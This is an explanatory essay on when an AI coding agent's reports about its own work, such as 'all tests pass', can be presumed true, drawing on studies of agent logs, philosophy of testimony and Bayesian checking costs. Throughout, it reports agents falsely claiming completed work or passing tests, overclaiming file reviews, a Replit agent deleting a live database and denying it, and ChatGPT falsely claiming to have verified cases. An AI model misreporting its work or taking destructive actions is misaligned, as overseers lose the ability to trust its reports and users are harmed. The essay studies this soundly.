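# When an AI system's reports about itself on simple matters can be presumed true

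## What an AI self-report is and what it means to presume it true

An AI self-report is a statement by an AI system about what it did, how it is set up, how its work turned out, what it knows, or what goes on inside it. Such statements became routine once language models began to work as agents, programs in which a model edits files, runs commands and then tells a user what happened. Much of the evidence about self-reports comes from software development, where logs of the agent's commands are often available.

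In a typical case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program. A few minutes later the agent writes, "I ran the test suite and all tests pass." A test suite is a set of small automatic checks, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. The developer can find out whether the agent's report is true by reading the command log or running the suite again, or can accept it and move on to the next job.

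Checking an agent's report every time uses up part of what the delegation saved, but not checking can have worse consequences. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded the point. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded machine time (the median was 5.6 minutes). Sometimes the stakes are higher. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. In a post that appears in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also falsely claimed that his unit tests passed, and that he found out only when a later process failed. This is one user's account, but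 it closely matches the test-suite example.

### Simple matters, presumptions and defeaters

The test-suite sentence is about a simple matter, meaning a question with a definite answer that a competent person could settle with modest effort. Whether a file still exists is a simple matter, unlike whether a new design will be easy to maintain.

A statement is checkable if evidence independent of the report could settle it. It counts as checked only once someone has looked at that evidence. People easily confuse the two and trust a report because a log exists, even though nobody has opened the log. Checkability depends on which records survive. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims by coding agents and could not resolve 56 of them, because the records did not show the state of the work at the relevant moment.

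To presume a statement true is to accept it by default, without separate evidence for it, and to stop accepting it if contrary evidence appears. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes legal presumptions as practical instructions to a decision-maker on how to proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. A presumption therefore differs from an estimate of probability. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, a court treats a defendant as innocent without first working out what share of defendants are innocent. Similarly, a developer who presumes a coding agent's test reports true has adopted a policy about when to check them, and the facts about coding agents may or may not justify that policy.

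A defeater is a reason to stop relying on a statement. It may suggest that the statement is false, as when the build server sends a notice that two tests failed. Or it may suggest that the source is unreliable on that point, as when the developer learns that the agent's test command prints "passed" whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separate psychological defeaters, which are doubts that the hearer actually has, from normative ones, which philosophers usually explain as doubts that the hearer ought to have. For example, a user who has never heard of an agent reporting tests that it did not run feels no doubt, but published evidence may mean that the user ought to have some.

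### Accuracy and honesty

A report is accurate if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the system represents as true. The word "represents" leaves open whether a language model has beliefs in the full human sense.

A self-report can be honest without being true, and the reverse. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". This left a line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that same line alongside error messages, and later validation found a formatting error. If the model took the line to mean that no errors existed, its report was honest but false.

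A report can also be dishonest but true. Suppose an agent repairs the last fault, runs the test suite, and then opens a log that shows one failing test. The log dates from before the repair, but the agent takes it as current. It writes "all tests pass" anyway, which happens to be true. The user isn't harmed this time, but the same conduct will produce a false report whenever the log is up to date.

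Many reports fit neither description well. An agent that never ran the suite may contain nothing that represents the tests as passing or as failing. Researchers who study work reports mostly avoid this problem by comparing the report with the record, without considering the model's state. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, though they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, under which an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Both definitions can be applied without determining the agent's intent.

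*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by first eliciting what a model represents as true and then testing whether the model contradicts this under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other. Ordinary users have no such procedure. Fortune (2025) reported that the Replit agent told Lemkin that a database rollback would not work. He then recovered the data himself, and supposed that the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the option.

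The developer judging a single test report needs to know whether it is accurate. Honesty matters for predicting the next report, because honest mistakes tend to recur under different conditions from dishonest statements.

### Five kinds of self-report

Self-reports differ in what could check them.

| Kind | Example | What could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions taken | "I deleted the old configuration file." | The command log, or the folder itself |
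| Settings and identity | "I have no internet access in this session." | Configuration files and the request that the software sends to the model |
| Results of work | "All tests pass." | A fresh run of the suite on the same version |
| Knowledge and confidence | "I am 90% sure that nothing else uses this function." | A search of the code; for the percentage, the outcomes of many such statements |
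| Internal states | "I was uneasy about that change." | Nothing that an ordinary user could consult |

The test-suite sentence reports an action (running the suite) and a result (the tests pass), and the first can be true without the second. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, describes such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases. The model had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the finished file.

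Actions are usually the easiest to check. Smyth and colleagues could tell from the tool-call record whether any content from a given file had ever reached the agent, and so at least whether the agent had opened the file.

Settings and identity include the model's name, its tools and its instructions. Much of this is plain text. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts the instructions, the list of tools, and a description of file permissions, network access and the current folder before the user's first message. The software also specifies which model receives the request. Someone with access to this information can compare it with the agent's description of itself.

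Results range from very simple matters, such as whether a set of tests passed, to complicated ones, such as whether a repair works under every condition that the user cares about, which may take days to establish. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done." The tests had passed, but the agent had uploaded the work to a different branch (a separate line of versions) from the one that the user's request concerned, so the delivery had not happened. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified. They collected only claims that users challenged and agents then conceded, so the figure describes the problems that users catch.

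A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an agent stated its confidence correctly, because an agent can correctly say it is "90% sure" and still turn out to be wrong. We need many such statements to check whether about nine in ten come true.

Internal states mostly fall outside simple matters. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, use "self-report" only for statements about internal states. They argue that such statements from current models are poor evidence, since they may reflect human writing in the training data, the incentives of later training, or explicit instructions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require such a report to be accurate and to be caused by the state it describes. To test accuracy, they trained models to make choices for fictitious characters with hidden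 numerical preferences, then compared the preferences implied by the choices with those the models stated. So a report of an internal state can sometimes be checked in a laboratory, when researchers have trained a known preference into the model. A report of unease can't be checked this way, whether or not a model can observe its own states.

### How a language model comes to write "all tests pass"

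A language model continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. Programmers often write that all tests pass, so that phrase is likely to follow an account of a finished repair, whether or not any tests ran.

Developers then train the model on example dialogues in which an assistant answers requests as the developers want. This training makes the model more likely to write in the first person and to end a task with a summary.

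Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, describe two sources of reward: people's comparisons between answers, and automatic outcomes such as whether the code passes its tests. Automatic outcomes don't measure whether the model's closing summary was true, and comparisons measure it only as far as the people making them can tell. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and the appearance of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure, but their study of session logs did not test this.

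The agent's record of its own work ties its report to the actual case. In Bolin's account of Codex, the software sends the model the instructions and the user's request. The model then outputs either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user, which ends the turn. Bolin's example of such a message, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", is a self-report.

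When all goes well, the output of the test run is in the text that the model reads before it writes its closing message. But the model can also write that message without having asked for the test command. The loop as Bolin describes it has no step that compares the message with the preceding text, and the user sees the same words whether or not the tests ran. In long sessions, Codex also replaces the text with a shorter stand-in once it passes a set length.

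### What the developer needs to know

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reliance from trust. Relying on a system means predicting its behaviour from its past performance, without considering its motives, while trust also involves expectations about its values and commitments. The paper argues that justified trust in an AI assistant depends on both competence and alignment between the interests of the assistant, developer and user. The decision about the test report similarly divides into two questions.

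One question is whether a developer may accept an agent's report without checking it because the agent's earlier reports were mostly true. This is hard to answer partly because the developer must decide which record to consult. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents on small jobs with a tempting shortcut, and most of the 14 configurations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. Smyth and colleagues assigned long file reviews, and agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The researchers warn against extending these rates to all agent work, since they designed the tasks to be demanding. Yang and colleagues sampled real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports, so a report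 with ten sound claims and one bad one counts as a failure.

Incentive divergence may also affect the presumption. It is a difference between what a system is rewarded for, or aims at, and what its developers want it to do, which here is to report truthfully. A developer learns little about how an agent reports failure from a long run of jobs that succeeded. *AgentSWE* offers a little evidence that the difference is real. The record contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Careless errors alone would presumably have turned up occasionally in both kinds of report. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer has more reason to check the log after "all tests pass" than after "two tests still fail", even when the same agent wrote both.

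## Philosophical arguments for believing a speaker by default, and whether they cover AI systems

Philosophers call any statement that a person makes to inform others "testimony", including everyday statements such as street directions. Most of what people know about history, distant countries or their own date of birth comes from testimony, and they often have no ground for believing it beyond the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability problem. Reductionists answer it by requiring evidence from observation, memory and inference that the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer needs no such evidence and may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt.

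A developer who installs a new coding agent and reads its first "all tests pass" faces the same problem. If a non-reductionist argument covers the agent, the developer may accept that first report. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence about agents of that kind before presuming the report true.

### Trust that follows a record

Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that nothing in a report itself connects it with the fact reported, and that people believe witnesses because they have usually found such reports to agree with the facts. He attributed this agreement to human traits known from experience: a fairly firm memory, an inclination to tell the truth, and shame at being caught in a falsehood. If people had not discovered these traits, he wrote, they would place no confidence in testimony.

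Hume therefore held that a hearer's confidence should match the record of past cases. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the hearer in doubt, while a hundred against one justify fairly strong assurance. The strength of the evidence depends on how consistently a particular kind of report has gone with a particular kind of fact. Hume also gave testimony less weight when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with too much hesitation or too much vehemence.

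This argument doesn't require the speaker to be human, so it also covers language models. But it gives no reason to trust a model before the model has its own record of accuracy, and people's record can't stand in for it. Someone who lies to colleagues about a test run has to face them the next day. If a user catches an agent in a falsehood, later sessions change only if someone records the incident in the agent's instructions or stored memory, or if the company behind the model uses it in training. So the developer has to establish a new record, and on Hume's account has to do this separately for each kind of report. A hundred accurate reports about which files an agent edited are little evidence that its reports of passing tests are accurate.

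C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992), objected that nobody could gather the evidence that Hume asks for. If "experience" means the experience of humanity in general, hearers know about it mainly from other people's reports, and the argument is circular. If it means each hearer's own observations, there are far too few of them. Most people have never seen a baby born or measured the immense distance to the stars, yet they know about both. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception.

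This objection is strong against a demand to justify human testimony as a whole, but much weaker against the same demand for coding agents' reports. A team can rerun the tests after each of an agent's first fifty reports and count the mismatches. Smyth and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they compared agents' final claims with the record of what the agents had opened. This evidence isn't circular, because it comes from logs and from human researchers, whose testimony Coady's argument does cover. A hearer who refused to believe any person without independent evidence would also lose most of what they know, while a developer who doesn't believe an agent without checking usually loses only the few minutes the check takes.

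Coady's second argument was about language. He imagined Martians whose reports never match the facts, and argued that a visitor could not work out what their words meant, or even that they were making reports. A community with a shared language must therefore get a fair number of its reports right. For the phrase "all tests pass", however, that community is programmers, who gave the phrase its meaning by using it mostly when tests had passed. A model that learned the phrase from them can write it intelligibly whether or not any tests have run.

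### Trust built into speakers and hearers

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, described two complementary natural dispositions. The "principle of veracity" is a tendency to speak the truth, which he thought so strong that even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. The "principle of credulity" is a tendency to believe what others say. Reid argued that people do not acquire this trust from experience, because small children believe everything they are told and become more guarded as they meet with deceit. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age.

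*Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates the disposition to believe others as a rule, "accept others' assertions", which people override when they notice certain warning signs. People have to learn these signs, and not everyone learns the same ones. On this account, someone who meets a new kind of speaker starts with the rule but knows few of the warning signs.

People also seem disposed to believe AI systems. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how a chatbot's conversational manner and use of "I" lead people to treat it as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person. They argue that this can produce unwarranted trust.

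But Reid's default leads to true beliefs only if speakers are disposed to tell the truth, and a language model would have to acquire that disposition in training. Learning to predict human text isn't enough, because a model can learn to write "the tests pass" as a truthful programmer would, without learning to run the tests first. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that greater ability alone doesn't produce the disposition either. Developers may be able to train it deliberately, but users can learn how well the training worked only by comparing the model's reports with the facts, so the argument still requires a track record.

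Reid thought that a benevolent creator had matched people's disposition to tell the truth with their disposition to believe what others tell them. A secular reader might attribute the match to evolution and long experience of living in groups. No comparable process has matched people's disposition to believe with the output of language models, which became widely available only a few years ago.

### Trust in whatever a source presents as true

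The most general argument for believing a speaker by default comes from Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993). Burge distinguishes justification, which consists of reasons the believer can grasp, from entitlement, which a person can have without being able to state it. According to his Acceptance Principle, a hearer is entitled to accept anything intelligible that a source presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

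Burge's argument for the principle begins with the claim that an intelligible message has content that can be true or false. Producing such content presupposes rational abilities, so an intelligible message has, on the face of it, a rational source. A rational source is in turn, on the face of it, a source of truth, because presenting the truth is one of the main functions of reason. Burge grants that a lie can be in the liar's interest, but he regards lying as a conflict between that interest and the wider function of reason, so the default stands until something in the particular case counts against it.

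The entitlement is a priori, meaning that its force does not come from experience. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) explains that Burge compares communication to the role of memory in a long deduction. Memory keeps the earlier steps available without adding to the reasons for the conclusion, and on his view the force of those reasons does not depend on how reliable memory is. He treats the psychological processes behind verbal communication the same way. A hearer therefore doesn't need to know a speaker's track record before believing them, although evidence of unreliability can still defeat the entitlement.

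Graham, a commentator on Burge, notes that Burge prefers the broad expression "present-as-true" to "assertion". The broader term can cover machines, which Burge discussed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). The standard example of a computer proof is that of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that relied on a computer to work through more cases than any person could check. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem by something like experiment, since their belief depended on confidence in a machine.

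Burge disagreed, arguing that the program simply automated human forms of mathematical reasoning, so Appel and Haken could gain a priori knowledge from its output. Duede and Davey endorse this reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The machine doesn't need a mind for this, because Burge's principle covers "resources for reason", such as memory and perception, as well as rational beings.

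Duede and Davey think that the opacity of current language models is an obstacle to extending this argument to them, even in mathematics. A model's output does have rational sources, since rational people wrote the text it learned from and others trained it to be useful. But while a person can understand the four colour program as a mechanised version of what a mathematician does, nobody can yet understand the computation that produces a language model's proof in this way. They suggest attaching a proof-checker, a program that automates human ways of checking proofs, and relying on that.

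A coding agent's work is similarly divided between a test program and a model. The test program follows steps that people wrote and can read, and when it prints "0 failed" it has automated a check that a person could do by hand. The agent's sentence "all tests pass" comes from the model. The model was trained on text that people wrote, which explains why the sentence is intelligible but doesn't connect it to the tests in this particular folder. Whether the tests passed is an empirical question, so a priori knowledge is not at stake, but the default entitlement could still apply. Burge's argument gives good support for accepting the test program's output by default, and much less for accepting the model's account of that output.

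### Watching the speaker for signs

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker denied that hearers have a right to believe speakers without assessing them. She accepted that nobody could prove human testimony in general reliable from scratch, but argued that hearers don't need such a proof. They need grounds for thinking that this speaker, on this occasion, is sincere and competent about this matter. They get these by monitoring the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, mostly without conscious effort, and may notice they are doing so only when something sounds wrong.

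*Conspiracies and Lyes* offers a reason to monitor speakers in a way that people don't monitor faculties such as perception and memory. A speaker can have good reason not to express what they believe, so it can be rational to reject testimony even when nothing has malfunctioned.

Fricker's approach assumes that hearers can observe the relevant signs and that those signs correlate with reliability. Hearers also bring a lot of background knowledge about people. For example, a colleague who says they have just run the tests is normally in a position to know. We can't assume the same of an AI agent, because its closing message may not depend on any test output.

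In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considered five strategies that people use to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar source, such as a website, and found problems with applying each of them to language models.

The first is to ask whether the source has authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any because it is indifferent to the truth, with a model of discourse but no independent model of the world. He considers a possible counterexample, a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, while a chatbot's training data mixes such games with everything else people write, including criticism of Shakespeare's play. His argument fits the 2023 ChatGPT, from which he took his examples, better than it fits a coding agent. An agent that has run a test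 command has the actual output in its context, as well as what programmers generally write about tests.

Two further strategies judge a claim by how plausible its style or content is. Among people, someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. This link fails for language models, because their training makes them produce expert-sounding prose whether or not the content is right. Checking whether the content is plausible helps only to catch absurd claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong. False work reports are seldom this easy to spot. "All tests pass" sounds plausible after a repair whether or not it is true, so a developer learns almost nothing from how plausible it sounds.

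Calibration, the fourth strategy, means testing a source on matters the hearer already knows about and then trusting it on others. It would be a strange coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the hearer's does. But ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and often terrible ones about the obscure thesis related to it.

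The last strategy, sampling, means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm that the opinions existed, it replied that it had verified them in legal databases, which it could not consult. This was a false self-report on a simple matter, whether it had taken an action.

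Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust a chatbot. Of the five strategies, calibration looks the most promising for self-reports. He objects that a single reliability figure for chatbots would make no sense, because results depend on the model, its version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. This is a good objection to using one figure for everything, but a team that uses one version of one agent for one kind of job holds most of those things fixed. It can check the agent's test reports against actual test runs. Applying the result to later test reports is a much shorter step than the one from inductive risk to an obscure thesis, though the result may not hold after the next update.

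Developers can also monitor an AI agent in some of the ways Fricker requires, but the useful signs that a report is untrustworthy are seldom in its wording. If an agent reports that it ran tests, a missing test command in the log is a much better sign than a hesitant tone. But a developer who reads the log is already checking the report and no longer presuming it true.

### Speaker or instrument

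Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), distinguished informants from mere sources of information. An informant tells the inquirer something, while a source of information is a state of affairs from which the inquirer can work something out. The same colleague can be an informant, by saying that it is raining, or a source, by walking in with a wet coat.

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) applies the distinction between informants and mere sources to AI systems, taking it from Craig by way of Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker). His example of a mere source is a thermometer, which people check for calibration but not for honesty. People ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, challenge what the informant says, and treat a retraction as meaningful. He argues that people mostly treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation,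 and that the design of chatbots encourages this.

Most philosophers of testimony would not count an AI system as an informant. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind this view: a testifier must have intentions, be assessable as a responsible agent, and be something people can trust and not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers have a sound basis for believing them. Sanford Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program, not the computer.

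Freiman agrees that machines lack these human characteristics and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony under four conditions: the output states or implies a proposition, an AI system generated it with no other human directly involved, the person perceives it much as they would a human statement, and the proposition is true. A coding agent's report fits this definition well, but a developer can't use the definition to decide when to believe one. It doesn't require the system to be reliable or the hearer to have a reason for believing the output. Read literally, it implies that a developer gains knowledge when an agent guesses that all tests pass and happens to be right.

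Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories of this kind do much to answer the important questions. He proposes modelling an AI system as a human testifier for a particular question, while keeping track of where the similarity fails. A developer can then ask what they would ask about a human witness without concluding that the system deserves the same default credibility.

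The instrument stance avoids the dispute about intentions. Heersmink and colleagues class beliefs formed from a language model's output as instrumental beliefs, like a belief about the temperature formed from a thermometer reading. They add that a language model is an unusual instrument because users can question it, and it can produce an admission of error when pressed. This difference can mislead users. If a developer asks "Are you sure?" and the agent replies that it never ran the tests, that reply is another output of the same system and needs its own track record.

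For simple matters, calibration is the better starting point because it requires comparisons that a developer can make. But it leaves out the possibility that a trained model's errors, unlike a thermometer's, depend on what was rewarded in training. Hume's question about whether witnesses have an interest in what they affirm therefore applies to a language model, even if the developer otherwise treats it as an instrument.

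### Accepting AI testimony on facts and dismissing it on feelings

Petruzella uses the distinction to argue that people treat chatbots' statements inconsistently. They assess a chatbot's claim that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 on its merits, but when it says that it finds a problem interesting, they say that it is "just saying that". They usually justify this by pointing out that the model learned to talk about feelings from human text. But it learned history from human text too, so this reason, applied evenly, would discredit both statements. Petruzella suspects that people draw the line where taking the testimony seriously would create moral obligations. He argues that people who dismiss such testimony this way could not detect feelings in AI systems if they existed, but he doesn't claim that they do.

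The best reply, which he gives himself, is that a model comes to make the two kinds of claim in different ways. Historians studied the evidence for the Battle of Hastings, their work went into the training text, and the model's answer derives from that work. The training text also contains many descriptions of human feelings, but these could teach a model only the words for reporting states of its own, and they give it no access to any such states.

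Petruzella answers that human reports of feelings have no external support of this kind either. He adds that people trust AI systems on history because they can check the answers, even though they haven't traced where any answer came from. He concedes that reports of feelings are harder to check, and that this may justify treating them somewhat differently. That is enough to defend greater caution about such reports. But people who accept a model's denial of feelings at face value while explaining away its claims to have them are still applying a double standard, because training shapes both.

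Self-reports on simple matters don't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. Petruzella distinguishes "operational" self-reports, such as a statement that the system has no access to real-time information, and observes that people often take these seriously. Such reports can be checked, as the date of a battle can. But the training text includes historians' work on the battle and nothing about whether a particular agent ran a test suite this morning, so it supports only the date. A model's excellent record on history is therefore no reason to believe its account of its own work.

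Petruzella also recommends initially giving equal weight to affirmations and denials of inner states. This is sensible where nobody can check either. For reports about work, the evidence can justify treating affirmations and denials differently. In *AgentSWE*, every report that the record contradicted was a claim that work was complete.

### When the presumption can begin

The arguments of Reid, Coady and Burge support presuming that what a person says is true, starting with a stranger's first sentence. None of them supports the same presumption for a language model's reports about its own work. Burge's argument comes closest, and a developer can use it to accept a test program's output from the first day. But the developer can presume that the agent's own report of "all tests pass" is true only after the agent has a track record, for the reasons Hume and Elizabeth Fricker gave.

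*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adopts a reliabilist view, on which an AI system's outputs can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything or intends to inform. On this view, a user might be justified in believing a reliable system before anyone has measured its reliability. That may be correct as an account of justification, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to open the log, because a reliable system and an unreliable one can write the same sentence.

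A developer can rely on a record compiled by others, such as published tests of the same version of an agent on the same kind of report, just as people trust a new thermometer because the manufacturer has tested others like it. Until there is a record, the developer doesn't have to treat the agent's first report as false. If the agent reports that the tests it ran passed, that may still be some evidence that they did, and the developer may reasonably act on it if little depends on the answer.

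## What a good overall record implies about a single report

Suppose the developer now has a record of 1,000 tasks the agent has finished. After each one, the developer compared the agent's report with a fresh run of the test suite. The agent succeeded on 950 tasks and failed on 50. It reported success on all 950 successes and on 25 of the failures.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure | Total |
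| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests pass | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Tests fail | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 reports, 975 (97.5%) match the facts. Of the 975 reports of success, 950 (97.4%) are true. But the agent admitted only 25 of its 50 failures, a miss rate of 50%.

The high accuracy mostly reflects how well the agent codes. If it had written "all tests pass" every time without running anything, its reports would still have been 95% accurate. Another agent could also reach 97.5% by admitting all 50 failures and wrongly reporting failure on 25 tasks that had succeeded. The developer could then believe every report of success from that agent, although its overall accuracy is the same as the first agent's.

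### Bayes' rule for a report of success

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fact in the light of some evidence. Here the fact is that the tests pass and the evidence is the agent's report of success. The calculation needs three rates:

- *f*, the rate of unfavourable facts, which here is the share of tasks that fail (5%)
- *m*, the miss rate, which is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes (50%)
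- *a*, the rate of false admissions, which is the share of successes that the agent reports as failures (0%)

True reports of success make up (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) of all tasks, and false ones make up *fm*. The probability that a report of success is true is therefore:

(1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) + *fm*]

In the example this is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.025), or 97.4%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the developer reads the report, the odds of success are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. A report of success multiplies those odds by (1 − *a*)/*m*, which is 2 here, making them 38 to 1. With a miss rate of 10%, a report of success would multiply the odds by 10 and be true 99.5% of the time. With a miss rate of 100%, it would leave the odds at 19 to 1, so the developer would learn nothing from it.

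Now suppose the developer gives the agent harder work, and 300 tasks in 1,000 fail. The agent still admits half of its failures. It makes 700 true reports of success and 150 false ones, so only 82.4% of its success reports are true. More than one in six are false, whereas a developer who relied on the old figure would expect one in 39.

Failure rates this high are common on difficult work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks. If the model admitted half of its failures on those tasks, its reports of success would be true about 81% of the time on DeepSWE and 72% on Terminal-Bench. The miss rate may well differ on hard tasks too, especially if training rewarded the appearance of success.

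False admissions of failure barely change how reliable an agent's reports of success are, but they make its reports of failure much less reliable. Suppose the agent in the first example also reports failure on 19 (2%) of its 950 successes. Its reports of success are still 97.4% accurate (931 out of 956), but only 25 of its 44 reports of failure are true. A developer who believed every report of failure would often try to fix working code.

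### When a check is worth its cost

Whether 97.4% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who wants to keep average costs down should accept a report unchecked when the chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss if it is, is less than the cost of checking it.

In the first example, a report of success has a 2.56% chance of being false. Suppose a check costs $20 of the developer's time. If an undetected failure would cost $1,000, accepting the report without checking costs $25.64 on average, so the developer should check. If the failure would cost $100, the average cost is only $2.56, so a $20 check isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is a failure that would cost $780.

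Checking all 975 reports of success would cost $19,500. Leaving them all unchecked would cost $25,000 if each hidden failure did $1,000 of damage, and $2,500 if each did $100. With the harder work, the break-even point falls to about $113 of damage per hidden failure, so it would still be slightly cheaper for the developer to accept reports unchecked when a failure would do $100 of damage.

This rule assumes that a check always finds the fault early enough to prevent the whole loss, but real checks are less dependable. If the fresh test run caught only 70% of the faults, it would save an average of $17.95 on a $1,000 job, less than the $20 it costs. That wouldn't make the report any more likely to be true, so the developer would need a better or cheaper check.

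The rule also uses average losses, which suits a team that handles many reports and risks only a moderate loss on each. A loss that would ruin the company warrants more caution than its average cost would justify.

Developers may not always have time to follow this rule. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that people with more and more to do will start cutting corners. A team that has worked out in advance which reports most need checking can at least skip the checks that matter least.

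### Which past reports count as the same kind

So far the calculation has treated all 1,000 tasks alike. Suppose instead that 900 of them were short and 100 were long. The agent failed 10 of the short tasks and reported success on one of those. It failed 40 of the long tasks and reported success on 24 of those. The totals are the same as before, but a report of success is true 99.9% of the time on a short task (890 out of 891) and 71% of the time on a long one (60 out of 84).

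A developer who used the 97.4% average would check some reports unnecessarily and accept others that should be checked. With $1,000 at stake, they would check every report, even on short jobs, where an unchecked report costs only $1.12 on average. With $100 at stake, they would accept every report, although on a long job this costs an average of $28.57, more than the check.

Statisticians call this difficulty the reference-class problem. A report belongs to many classes, such as all reports by this agent, its reports about tests, and its reports about tests at the end of a long job in this project. The share of true reports may differ among these classes. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer past cases, and the narrowest contains only the report itself. No formula determines the right class, so the developer has to know, or guess, which differences affect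 the failure rate or the miss rate.

Failure rates clearly depend on the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 68% on DeepSWE, passed only 4.8% of its attempts on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, and the best model passed 10.8%. In *DAYJOB*, agents do tax work from client records and have to meet 95% of the scoring criteria to pass. Surge AI designed it to be hard, and the two benchmarks measure different things, but a failure rate on one kind of work still can't be assumed to hold for the other.

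The version also matters, even when the name stays the same. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, three weeks after its launch there. In OpenAI's own safety document, the new version had a higher rate of factual errors than the old one on all six measures, though both made fewer errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A record that a user compiled over those three weeks would have been of a slightly different model from the one they were now using.

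How far to rely on a model's confidence depends partly on the subject. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions after researchers had matched the models' confidence to their accuracy on mathematics. The match mostly didn't carry over, and it didn't carry over from facts to mathematics either.

A sensible approach is to keep separate records for each version, each kind of statement and each broad kind of job, and to merge them only where their error rates are similar. If a class has too few cases, the developer can start from the error rate in the wider class and adjust it as new cases come in. Reports of success and reports of failure always need separate records, because their errors have different causes and consequences.

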